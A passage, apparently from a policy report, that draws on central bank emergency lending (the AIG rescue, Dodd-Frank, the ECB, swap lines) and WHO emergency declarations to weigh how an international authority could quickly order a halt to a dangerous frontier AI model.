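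The governing body could decide in advance how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm. A state that hosted a leading developer might say five times worse, which would mean ordering a halt only if the chance of a real crisis was at least about 17 percent. A state with no developers might say 500 times, which would lower the threshold to about 0.2 percent. A flagged signal with an 8 percent chance of being real would lead to a halt under the second rule but not the first. By voting on the ratio, states could influence every later order without meeting during the crisis.

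## How central banks act as lenders of last resort

Emergency lending by central banks is the best example for defenders of pre-authorization. A legislature writes the rules, sometimes decades before anyone uses them, and a few officials can then lend billions of dollars within days or hours. In recent crises, central banks have usually lent quickly and been repaid, but they have not always followed the rules.

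### Why a panic needs a lender within hours

Banks promise their depositors cash on demand but lend most of the money out for years. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It holds 10 in cash, plus loans that will bring in 95 over the next year, so it is solvent. But if it had to sell the loans today, buyers would pay only 60, and the bank could meet only the first 70 of withdrawals. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw first, even if she thinks the bank is sound.

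A central bank can stop the run by lending the bank 90 for a year at 5 percent, with the bank's loans as collateral. The bank can then pay every depositor, and the 95 it collects on its loans will cover the 94.5 it owes the central bank. Once depositors know this, few have a reason to withdraw. Ideally, as the economist Humphrey notes, the promise to lend would end the panic before the central bank had lent anything. But the central bank has to act before the bank sells its loans for 60, and it may have less than a day.

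The classic rule for such lending comes from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist. As OMFIF's *Lender of last resort regimes must improve in wake of Credit Suisse* (2024) restates it, central banks should make clear that they will lend early and without limit, to sound firms, against good collateral, and at higher rates than in normal times. A limit would restart the race to withdraw. The collateral protects the central bank, and the high rate discourages firms that could borrow elsewhere. The difficult part is telling which firms are sound, and officials may have only a few hours to do it. If the loans in the example were going to bring in only 70, the bank would be insolvent and the central bank would lose money.

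Bagehot had watched the Bank of England handle the panic of May 1866, when Overend, Gurney and Company, a large London finance house, stopped paying its debts. People in the City asked the government to let the Bank issue more notes than the law allowed, but the directors had to act before permission came. The Bank's governor later told its shareholders that it had lent half its reserves "before the Chancellor of the Exchequer was perhaps out of his bed". The Bank lent £45 million in three months.

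Bagehot complained in *Lombard Street* that Parliament had never assigned the Bank of England the duty of lending in a panic, and that some of the Bank's own directors denied having one. One director, Thomson Hankey, called the idea that banks could rely on the Bank for cash "the most mischievous doctrine" ever put forward in English banking. The practice was nevertheless well established. Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini found in *Bagehot for beginners* that lending freely against good collateral had developed gradually after 1847. Bagehot wanted the Bank to say openly whether it would do the same in the next panic, because depositors who are unsure of rescue still have a reason to run. Announcing the rule in advance can therefore help prevent a run before the Bank makes any loans.

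### Section 13(3) and the rescue of AIG

The US Congress wrote its version of the rule during the Depression. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, the 1932 provision behind the AIG rescue, let the Federal Reserve (the Fed) lend to people and companies other than banks. Alvarez (2010), in *Government assistance to AIG*, lists the five conditions that applied in 2008, when he was the Fed's general counsel:

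- the Fed's Board of Governors had to find that "unusual and exigent circumstances" existed;
- at least five governors had to vote for the loan;
- the regional Reserve Bank making the loan had to be satisfied with the collateral;
- the Reserve Bank needed evidence that the borrower could not get enough credit from other banks;
- the Board had to review and set the interest rate.

The trigger is vague, and the officials who want to lend decide whether it has been met. This hardly mattered for decades. The Fed made 123 loans to businesses under the section between 1932 and 1936, totaling $1.5 million, according to *Federal Reserve*, a Congressional Research Service report on emergency lending. It then lent nothing under the section to companies outside banking until 2008.

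An emergency loan needed the votes of five governors. Two of the Board's seven seats were empty in September 2008, so any one of the remaining governors could have blocked a loan. According to the Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit*, current rules allow as few as two governors to approve a loan if the others are unavailable.

AIG, the world's largest insurer, had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. As those securities lost value, AIG had to hand over more and more cash. Judge Wheeler (2015) reconstructed what happened next from testimony and emails in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States*.

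| September 2008 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Friday 12, morning | AIG's chief executive tells Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, that it needs $13 billion to $18 billion |
| Sunday 14 | AIG's estimate reaches $45 billion |
| Monday 15 | The investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy; AIG's estimate reaches at least $75 billion |
| Tuesday 16 | An overnight attempt to arrange a private loan fails; the five governors approve a loan of up to $85 billion |
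| Tuesday, about 5:00 pm | AIG's board meets, after Geithner gives it two hours to accept |
| Tuesday, 8:44 pm | AIG faxes its signature to the New York Fed |

The Federal Reserve (2008) announced the loan to AIG at nine that evening. By Friday it had advanced $37 billion, according to its *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*. The rescue took four and a half days from the first call. The governors met only once, and most of the time went on looking for a private lender and working out how much AIG needed.

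Officials were slower to detect the problem. The New York Fed had set up a team in August to study AIG's cash position, and one of its analysts warned that the company was under growing pressure, according to *September 2008*, a chapter of the FCIC's official inquiry into the crisis. But the agency that supervised AIG was "generally comfortable". The Treasury later defended the rescue by saying officials had only hours to decide. Elizabeth Warren, who chaired a congressional oversight panel, replied that time was short partly because of decisions made over the previous three days and three months, according to Truthout. An authority with fast emergency powers can end up rushing decisions that better monitoring would have given it time to consider.

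The officials also went beyond the measures Congress had listed. In return for the loan, the government took 79.9 percent of AIG. The governors had approved warrants, which are options to buy shares and carry no vote until they are used. The New York Fed later replaced these with voting shares, a change the governors never voted on. One of its outside lawyers wrote that the government was "on thin ice and they know it". Wheeler ruled that section 13(3) allowed the government to make loans but not to take shares. He awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and left its shareholders with nothing.

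In 2017, almost nine years after the rescue, an appeals court held that the shareholders had no right to bring these claims, which belonged to AIG itself. The court left open whether the Fed had broken the law, according to JURIST's *Appeals court upholds AIG bailout* (2017).

The lending went well financially but badly politically. Section 13(3) credit peaked at $710 billion in November 2008, and the Congressional Research Service reports that borrowers repaid all of it with interest, leaving the Fed a profit of more than $30 billion. But AIG's creditors and trading partners got all their money back, and the oversight panel thought the government could have pressed them to share the cost (Luhby, 2010, *AIG bailout spared Wall Street, watchdog says*).

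### The tighter rules of 2010

Congress rewrote section 13(3) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The AIG loan was one reason, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Fed's Emergency Lending Powers Explained*. The table compares the law in September 2008 with the current text that the Federal Reserve publishes.

| Rule | September 2008 | Since 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Unusual and exigent circumstances | The same |
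| Vote | Five governors | The same |
| Who may borrow | Any individual, partnership or corporation | Solvent participants in a programme with "broad-based eligibility" |
| Treasury | No formal role | The Treasury secretary must approve each programme in advance |
| Collateral | Enough to satisfy the Reserve Bank | Also enough to protect taxpayers from losses |
| Reports to Congress | None required by the section | Within 7 days, then every 30 days |

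Congress kept the vague trigger but tightened nearly everything else. The Fed may no longer set up a programme to save a single company, and its own regulation requires at least five firms to be eligible for each programme. This makes favouritism harder without requiring anyone to predict the next crisis. A treaty on frontier AI could similarly require an emergency order to apply to every model with the same dangerous ability, rather than to a named company. That would ease the worry that officials might halt one firm's model and spare its rival's.

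Jeb Hensarling, who chaired the House committee on financial services, said Dodd-Frank had "tried but failed" to restrain emergency lending, and the House twice passed bills to limit it further. Janet Yellen, then head of the Fed, objected that such limits would in effect abolish the Fed's remaining ability to act in a crisis.

### Did the new rules slow the Fed down?

The Covid-19 pandemic was the first real test of the new rules. Between 17 and 23 March 2020, the Fed announced six programmes under section 13(3) to support markets such as those for company debt and securities backed by consumer loans. The Treasury secretary approved all six and pledged $50 billion to cover losses. The Board again had only five members, so one governor could have stopped any of the programmes. There is little sign that the rules caused any delay.

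The two corporate bond programmes worked much as Humphrey's ideal lender would. Companies found it easier to borrow almost immediately after the Fed announced them on 23 March, although it bought nothing until May. The programmes bought only about $14 billion of the $750 billion of debt they could eventually have bought.

Congress also acted fairly quickly. On 27 March, ten days after the first announcement, it made up to $454 billion available to back the Fed's lending. The Fed's programmes kept the markets functioning while Congress debated, and defenders of pre-authorization would like an AI authority to work in the same way.

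The Treasury's consent mattered more when the programmes ended. In November 2020, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend the ones that relied on the new money, although the Fed publicly said it would rather keep them, and they expired at the end of the year. Congress then barred the Fed from reopening those for corporate bonds, municipal debt and medium-sized businesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19*. The programmes were rolled back because officials outside the Fed controlled their renewal.

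The second test was faster. On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion. The next day they asked for about $100 billion more, and regulators closed the bank. On Sunday evening, the Fed announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which offered banks loans of up to a year with $25 billion of Treasury backing. That weekend, the Fed's governors, the board of the federal deposit insurer and the Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, also agreed to protect deposits above the normal insurance limit. Several bodies can evidently agree within two days if their members know in advance whose consent the law requires.

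The program departed from Bagehot's rule in two ways. It valued government bonds at face value, although many were worth much less. Its interest rate was also low enough that, by late 2023, banks could profit by borrowing from the Fed and depositing the money back there. For some months, the program therefore subsidized banks that were in no danger. Lending peaked at about $168 billion in January 2024, when the Fed raised the rate, and the program stopped making loans that March, as scheduled.

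In both episodes the Treasury secretary wanted the Fed to act, so neither tested what would happen if the secretary refused to approve a programme during a panic. Fed lending also came too late for Silicon Valley Bank itself, which had pledged little collateral in advance and could not move more to the Fed in time.

### Who controls the votes

The Treasury's veto gives the president some influence over emergency lending, and he would have more if he could also replace the governors. Whether he can has been an open question since 2025. That February, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit important regulations to the White House. His order exempted the Fed's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks, and did not mention emergency lending. In May, the Supreme Court let him remove members of two other agencies while their lawsuits continued, but described the Fed as a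 "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity".

Three months later, Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, one of the governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. She sued, and the courts let her keep working while they considered the case. The case matters because a section 13(3) loan normally needs five governors' votes. A president who could dismiss governors at will could keep replacing them until five agreed with his Treasury secretary, and the two consents that Congress required in 2010 would no longer be independent. An AI treaty that required two bodies to approve an order would have the same weakness if one powerful state could appoint the members of both.

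### The European Central Bank and the limits of a treaty

The European Central Bank (ECB) is a closer parallel for an assembly of states, because it acts for many countries under a treaty. Article 123 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the ECB to lend to governments or buy debt "directly from them". The drafters feared that governments would borrow recklessly if they could count on a rescue.

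In May 2010, investors were refusing to lend to Greece and had begun to doubt other governments. The ECB announced that it would buy government bonds from investors, rather than from the governments, and eventually bought about €220 billion, but the panic returned. In July 2012, the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September, the bank offered to buy unlimited amounts of short-term bonds from any member state that accepted a program of reforms. It never bought any bonds under this second scheme, but borrowing costs in Spain and Italy fell sharply.

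Critics said both schemes evaded the ban, because a government can easily sell bonds if investors know the ECB will buy them later. Kreuder-Sonnen describes the episode as an abrupt self-empowerment in which the bank became a lender of last resort to governments, a role the treaties had rather explicitly denied it. The bank also made its help conditional on spending cuts and other reforms, although the treaties leave economic policy to each country. Jean-Claude Trichet, the ECB's president in 2010, justified the first purchases by citing "exceptional circumstances".

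Kreuder-Sonnen adds that most euro area governments, including Germany's, privately supported the European Central Bank, even though the head of Germany's central bank opposed it. Their support made the purchases less of a revolt against the member states, but it was a poor substitute for a public vote, because governments could get the rescue they wanted without defending it to their voters.

The courts ruled later, mostly in the ECB's favor. Germany's Constitutional Court doubted that the 2012 scheme was lawful and in 2014 referred the question to the EU's highest court, its first such referral. In June 2015, the EU court upheld the scheme, provided that the ECB did not let governments count on its purchases when they issued bonds. The German court accepted this a year later. But in May 2020 it ruled that the ECB had exceeded its powers in a larger bond-buying program begun in 2015, because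 the bank had not shown that it weighed the economic side effects. The ECB supplied more documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued.

The ECB serves well over a dozen states and can still act quickly, because its council votes by majority and no single country can block a decision. Those states can do little afterwards, because they can amend its governing treaty only unanimously. The threat of an override, which restrains the central banker in Lohmann's model, is therefore weak.

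### Dollar swap lines: speed without a vote

Foreign banks borrow heavily in dollars, which their own central banks cannot create. In a swap, the Fed gives a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for its currency, and the two agree to reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate, with interest. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own banks and bears the loss if they fail to repay.

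The Fed opened its first dollar swap lines of the 2007–2009 crisis in December 2007 and had lines with fourteen central banks by the end of October 2008. Lending through them peaked at about $580 billion in December 2008. In 2013, the Fed made five of them permanent, with the central banks of Canada, the euro area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. On 19 March 2020, it opened temporary lines with nine other central banks.

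The Fed's interest-rate committee approves these lines under its ordinary powers, not section 13(3), and the countries that need the dollars have no vote. In 2008, the committee gave lines to Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea but turned down Iceland, whose banks were collapsing. The choice depended largely on which countries mattered to the world financial system and to the United States.

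Swap lines therefore support the speed objection to broad decision rights over frontier AI. The US Federal Reserve acted quickly for much of the world without sharing any decisions, and the countries it helped were grateful. But those countries had no decision right, and Iceland had neither a decision right nor a share of the benefits. A country that relied on the US government to halt a dangerous model would be in much the same position.

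This help can also become openly political. In October 2025, the US Treasury, rather than the Fed, agreed to a $20 billion swap line with Argentina shortly before Argentina's midterm elections. Trump suggested the United States would be less generous if President Javier Milei's side lost.

### Why lending is easier than halting

Tucker (2009) argues in *The Repertoire of Official Sector Interventions in the Financial System* that "everything" about central banking follows from the fact that a central bank's debts are the economy's basic money. When the Fed makes a loan, it adds a number to the borrower's account, and every bank in the country accepts that number as payment. The Fed can do this without any government or company having to obey an order, and the Congressional Research Service describes its ability to fund the 2020 programmes as virtually unlimited. In 1866, by contrast, gold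 and a legal limit on notes restricted what the Bank of England could lend, which is why using half its reserves in a morning was so alarming.

The borrower also wants the loan. AIG hated the terms but signed within hours because the alternative was bankruptcy. An AI developer would resist a halt, so carrying it out would take longer, even if the decision to halt took only an hour.

A mistaken emergency loan also does less harm than a mistaken halt. If the Fed lends to a bank that turns out not to have needed the money, the bank repays it with interest, whereas a mistaken halt brings in no money to cover the harm it does. However, firms that expect a rescue may take more risks. Geithner gave this as a reason for discouraging AIG when it asked about borrowing in July 2008. Central banks try to limit this risk-taking by supervising banks in normal times. AI developers might likewise spend less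 on monitoring their own systems if they expected an outside authority to catch failures, so that authority would need regular access to their records as well as emergency powers.

A lender of last resort also has a fairly narrow goal, which is to keep sound institutions supplied with cash until the panic ends. Officials can see within days whether withdrawals have slowed. Tucker nevertheless warns that taxpayers bear any losses through the treasury, so a central bank that lends too widely starts making decisions about public spending. That would breach his condition that unelected officials should not make big choices about who gains and loses. An order to halt a leading AI model would breach that condition from the start.

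Some of the central banks' advantage comes from preparation, which an AI authority could copy. Banks can pledge collateral long before they need a loan. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged too little and could not borrow enough in time when its depositors ran. States could similarly require developers to install and test a shutdown procedure before releasing a model. Without something like that, the authority would have to ask a cloud company to switch off the computers, much as Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, had to ask JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs on 15 September 2008 to organize a private loan for AIG. The two banks worked through the night, but the other banks declined to lend.

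## How the World Health Organization declares emergencies

Nearly every state in the world had a vote on the rules under which the World Health Organization (WHO) declares a health emergency. That makes the WHO the closest precedent in breadth for giving many states a say over frontier AI. Those rules, the International Health Regulations, bound 196 countries, including all 194 WHO members, by the WHO's count before the United States left. They let a single official, the Director-General, declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) without a vote by those countries. But unlike a central bank, which can create the money it lends, the WHO can do little more than warn and advise.

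### SARS and an alarm without authority

The WHO's earlier regulations covered only a short list of diseases, which by 2003 had shrunk to cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia that spread from southern China, was not on the list. China reported an outbreak to the WHO on 11 February 2003, about three months after the first cases. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. In April it advised travelers to postpone unnecessary trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and later to Beijing and Toronto. It also relied on unofficial reports when China held back information.

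The regulations gave the WHO no power to do this. Canada objected to the advice on Toronto, which the WHO withdrew within a week. But the outbreak was over by July, after 774 deaths, and most governments were pleased with the result. In May 2003, the World Health Assembly, where each member state has one vote, asked the Director-General to keep using unofficial reports and to issue alerts when necessary. Two years later, the Assembly wrote these powers into new regulations. In Kreuder-Sonnen's terms, this was a ratchet, although the states added procedures and time limits when they made the powers permanent.

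### From a first report to a declaration

The new regulations took effect in June 2007. Under the WHO's constitution, such regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. An ordinary treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can take years and usually leaves many states out.

A declaration normally involves five steps:

1. A state has 48 hours to assess a worrying event. It must then notify the WHO within 24 hours if it answers yes to at least two of four questions: whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. States must always report certain diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. The WHO can also ask a state to verify an unofficial report.
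2. The Director-General considers whether the event meets the definition of a PHEIC. It must be extraordinary, pose a health risk to other states through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response.
3. An Emergency Committee gives its advice. The Director-General picks its members for each event from a roster of experts, and at least one should be an expert whom the affected state has nominated.
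4. The Director-General decides, after consulting the affected state. That state has no veto. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General asks for the committee's advice and then makes the decision.
5. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he or she extends them.

The definition sets no numerical thresholds. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) shows how the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, applied it to an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. He called the outbreak extraordinary because there were 80 suspected deaths, that species of the virus had no approved vaccine, and eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested many undetected cases. Two infected travelers had already reached Kampala, so the outbreak clearly threatened other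 states. He also found that only a coordinated response could establish how far it had spread.

The rules for choosing recommendations are also loose. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The limits of emergency mechanisms* (2014), the Director-General has considerable freedom over whether to consider the listed criteria. States may tolerate this discretion because a declaration obliges them to do little.

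### The nine declarations

Directors-General have declared nine emergencies since 2009.

| Emergency | First notice to the WHO | Declared | Gap in days | Ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swine flu | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 | August 2010 |
| Polio | No single notice | 5 May 2014 | Not applicable | Still in force |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | March 2016 |
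| Zika and birth defects | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 94 | November 2016 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | May 2023 |
| Mpox, worldwide | 13 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 71 | May 2023 |
| Mpox, new strain in Africa | No single notice; strain detected in September 2023 | 14 August 2024 | About 11 months from detection | September 2025 |
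| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | Still in force |

Choosing the starting dates takes some judgment. Brazil, for example, reported an unexplained rash in March 2015, seven months before it reported the birth defects that led to the Zika declaration. Among the seven emergencies with a clear first notice, the median gap between that notice and the declaration was 71 days. The gaps did not shrink steadily, and the longest came ten years after the first declaration.

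In *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses* (2018), Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg compared the responses to swine flu, Ebola in West Africa and Zika. They suggested that the response was faster when Americans were infected and when the outbreak did not coincide with holidays. Three outbreaks are too few to establish either pattern, but the first raises the concern that the speed of a response may depend on who is infected.

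Some emergencies have continued past the three-month limit. In the current Ebola epidemic, the committee met again in August and Tedros kept the emergency in force, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). He did so again in November. Polio has been an emergency for more than twelve years, and its committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. Under the regulations, temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual assembly after a declaration, yet the WHO has kept renewing those for polio. The official who declares the emergency also renews it, as with American national emergencies.

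### Swine flu and the backlash

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 25 April 2009, less than two weeks after Mexico reported an outbreak of respiratory illness. In June, she raised swine flu to the highest level on the WHO's separate scale for influenza pandemics. This activated vaccine contracts that several governments had signed in advance. Most cases then turned out to be mild. France used about 6 million of the 94 million doses it had ordered.

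In 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger of the H1N1 influenza pandemic. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that experts who had helped write the WHO's influenza guidance had done paid work for drug companies. The WHO had kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret to protect them from pressure, so outsiders could not check them for conflicts of interest. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing, and the WHO now publishes the members' names.

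It is hard to say whether the 2009 H1N1 declaration was a false alarm. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but later estimates for the first year range from about 150,000 to 575,000. A larger share of the dead were under 65 than in ordinary influenza seasons. Chan had to decide before anyone knew how deadly the virus was, and even a good trigger produces some false alarms.

### Ebola and the cost of waiting

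Guinea reported Ebola to the WHO on 23 March 2014. On 21 June, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. Chan did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when the affected countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 932 deaths. Internal emails that the Associated Press later obtained show senior officials worrying that a declaration would anger the affected governments and harm their economies. The backlash over swine flu may have made them more cautious, although budget cuts had also weakened the WHO's ability to respond to outbreaks.

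The epidemic eventually killed at least 11,325 people, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). That September, WHO researchers estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling about every 24 days. At that rate, an outbreak would have quadrupled in the 48 days between the charity's warning and the declaration.

An earlier declaration would have slowed this growth only if it had brought help sooner. After the actual declaration, 39 days passed before President Obama announced that he was sending about 3,000 troops to build treatment centers and train health workers. Still, governments that had done little for months did more after the declaration, so declaring late probably led to more deaths.

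The WHO took even longer to declare an emergency over the next large Ebola outbreak, in eastern Congo. The Emergency Committee advised against a declaration in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. In April, it said there was "no added benefit" to declaring an emergency, although the regulations do not make benefit a criterion. In June, it judged the risk of global spread to be low and worried that a declaration could damage Congo's economy. By then, more than 1,400 people had died. The committee changed its advice in July, after a case appeared in Goma, a city of a million people with an international airport.

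This delay was probably less harmful than the one in 2014, because health workers had been vaccinating people since the first weeks. But it shows how experts who are asked whether something is dangerous can end up judging the consequences of saying so. Evaluators of an AI model might similarly hesitate to call it dangerous if they knew the finding would ruin its developer, which is another reason to leave the choice of measure to somebody else.

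### COVID-19 and the week of division

The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Tedros convened the Emergency Committee on 22 January 2020. Its members were split almost evenly and were still divided when they met the next day. Some thought they had too little information, and the committee suggested that the WHO create an intermediate level of alert. Tedros could have declared an emergency anyway but did not.

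He declared one on 30 January, after the committee met again and agreed. The number of confirmed cases worldwide had risen from 581 to 7,818 in that week, partly because laboratories were testing more people. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of the pandemic at the assembly's request, concluded in 2021 that he could have declared the emergency on 22 January.

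However, many governments did little with the warning. On 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 known cases outside China, the WHO advised every country to prepare to find, isolate and trace new ones. The panel called February a lost month, in which most countries chose to wait and see. Many took strong measures only in March, when the virus was spreading widely and hospitals were filling up. On 11 March, Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. The word had no legal force under the regulations, but it attracted much more attention than the formal declaration had. The WHO's eight-day delay therefore probably mattered less than the weeks governments lost afterwards.

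### Decisions without the committee's agreement

In June 2022, the Emergency Committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease spreading in countries where it had rarely appeared. At its next meeting, on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Director-General Tedros declared an emergency two days later, when there were about 17,000 cases in 75 countries. No Director-General had previously gone against the committee's advice in this way, but the regulations allowed it because the committee only gives advice.

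He went further in May 2026, when he declared the Ebola emergency before the committee had met, which was another first, and told reporters that the situation required urgent action, according to WHO (2026). He had consulted the health ministers of both countries. The committee met on 19 May, two days after the declaration, and agreed with him.

Acting first and seeking confirmation afterwards, as Canada's cabinet does, saves time when the experts are hard to assemble or evenly split. But the WHO's arrangement depends heavily on one person's judgment, since the Director-General may ignore a committee that recommends declaring an emergency. The states that wrote the regulations have no vote on the declaration, and the assembly has no procedure for confirming or ending it.

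### What states do after a declaration

Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) explains that the recommendations are not legally binding and that states need not write them into domestic law. But Article 43 of the regulations limits states that go further than the WHO advises. Their extra measures must rest on scientific evidence and must not restrict travel or trade more than necessary. These states must also tell the WHO about the measures within 48 hours and explain their reasons. The WHO can ask a government to reconsider, but it cannot fine or suspend one that refuses.

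States have often ignored both the advice and the limits. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare, 2017) found that 58 countries exceeded or disregarded the advice. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in the worst-affected countries. In February 2020, the WHO counted 72 states restricting travel because of COVID-19. Only 23 of them had reported their measures to it.

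Several governments again restricted travel against the WHO's advice during the 2026 Ebola outbreak. The WHO said on 17 May that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade. The next day, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) lists the bans that followed in Jordan, Bahrain and Canada. The WHO's formal recommendations of 22 May also did not support refusing entry to travelers (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). At the end of the month, Tedros, the WHO's director-general, asked governments to reconsider (Anadolu Agency, *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026). In July, the United States tightened its rules and stopped its own citizens in Congo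 from flying straight home on commercial flights. The European Union, however, followed the WHO's advice and rejected an American request to impose restrictions.

Ignoring the WHO can be the right decision. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had very few COVID-19 deaths for nearly two years. But Völkerrechtsblog notes that studies of past outbreaks have found that travel restrictions delay the spread of disease rather than prevent it, and do little without testing and contact tracing. Travel bans also slow detection, because a government that expects to lose flights and tourists if it reports an outbreak has a reason to keep quiet about the next one. A developer that expected an immediate halt after every report would have a similar reason to hide a dangerous test result.

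A declaration can still change what governments do. According to research that Völkerrechtsblog cites, governments routinely invoked WHO declarations in their COVID-19 decrees, and courts considered the declarations when deciding whether restrictions were lawful. The declaration helped officials justify measures they already wanted to take, but it could not compel reluctant officials to act.

### The 2024 amendments and the American withdrawal

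After COVID-19, many states wanted to revise the rules. Berman and Sharma (2024) describe two parallel efforts, one to amend the International Health Regulations and one to write a new pandemic treaty. The WHO's Executive Board called for amendments in January 2022, the World Health Assembly adopted them on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. The process took three years and eight months from the board's call, a long time given how quickly AI develops.

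The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely within and between several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
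- it requires rapid, fair and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society.

The new level gives the Director-General no power to command states. Some governments had proposed making recommendations binding, but the final text kept the word "non-binding". The assembly also left out an intermediate alert below a PHEIC, which might have helped the divided committee in January 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*, the amendments did create a mechanism to coordinate funding, which supporters of the regulations had long wanted because poorer countries struggle to pay for surveillance.

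The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, arguing that they threatened American sovereignty. It had already given notice that it would leave the WHO, and it left in January 2026. The rule that silence counts as consent helped to bring in most countries, but it could not prevent a powerful country from leaving.

The departure also weakened detection. The United States had been the WHO's largest contributor, and Völkerrechtsblog reports that losing its money forced cuts to programs in Congo and Uganda. The US government had separately cancelled about 80 percent of the global health awards from its aid agency, USAID. Thousands of community health workers who used to notice unusual illnesses lost their jobs. As a result, American officials learned of the 2026 outbreak only after it had crossed a border.

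The second reform, the Pandemic Agreement, is not yet in force. The assembly adopted it in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none, with 11 abstentions. States cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and other benefits that come from them. They were still negotiating that annex in July 2026, according to WHO (2026). The agreement explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination, because many governments would not have accepted it otherwise.

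### Which delay the regulations shortened

The 2026 Ebola outbreak was the first emergency under the amended regulations, and it shows which steps now take the most time. The dates come from WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) and its other outbreak reports.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First known symptoms until an alert reached the WHO | 25 April to 5 May | 10 |
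| Alert until a laboratory identified the virus | 5 to 15 May | 10 |
| Identification until the declaration | 15 to 17 May | 2 |
| Declaration until the formal recommendations | 17 to 22 May | 5 |

Detection took 20 of the 22 days before the declaration. It probably took longer, since the first known patient may not have been the first person infected. The last five days made little difference, because Tedros had published detailed advice with his declaration. In October, the WHO set a goal of enabling every country to detect new threats within 24 hours by 2030 (WHO, 2026).

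The quick decision did not stop the epidemic. By 20 May, Tedros had approved $3.9 million from the WHO's emergency fund, a tiny amount compared with what central banks lend in a panic. Fighting and restrictions on movement kept health workers from reaching many people who might be infected. On 21 May, they were following up only 21 percent of known contacts (WHO 2026). By 17 November, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Most of the harm came after the declaration, though nobody can know how many more people would have died if it had come later.

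The 2005 regulations can shorten only the time it takes to decide, and they have not done so reliably. The WHO took 30 days to declare an emergency over COVID-19 in 2020, about as long as the 29 days between China's report and the global alert it issued in 2003 without any legal authority. The 2026 decision took two days, in good part because the Director-General was willing to act before the committee met. The regulations mainly made the alarm lawful, set agreed criteria for it and required states to report.

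This record weakens one part of the speed objection. The long delays came from a small committee and a single official, not from the need for 196 countries to agree, which suggests that leaving a decision to a few people does not guarantee speed. But the power those countries gave the WHO is not binding. An AI authority on the same model could warn 190 governments about a dangerous system within two days, but the system would keep running until its developer or the host government chose to stop it.

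## Binding powers of the UN Security Council and the International Energy Agency

States have occasionally gone further than they did with the WHO and agreed beforehand to obey a smaller body in an emergency. The UN Security Council can order sanctions and authorize war on behalf of 193 states. The treaty of the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of 32 mostly oil-importing countries, obliges members to cut consumption and share oil in a severe shortage. The Council has used its powers many times, even though any one of five states can veto their use. IEA members have never used the oil-sharing system, which no single state can block.

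### Article 24 and the invasion of Kuwait

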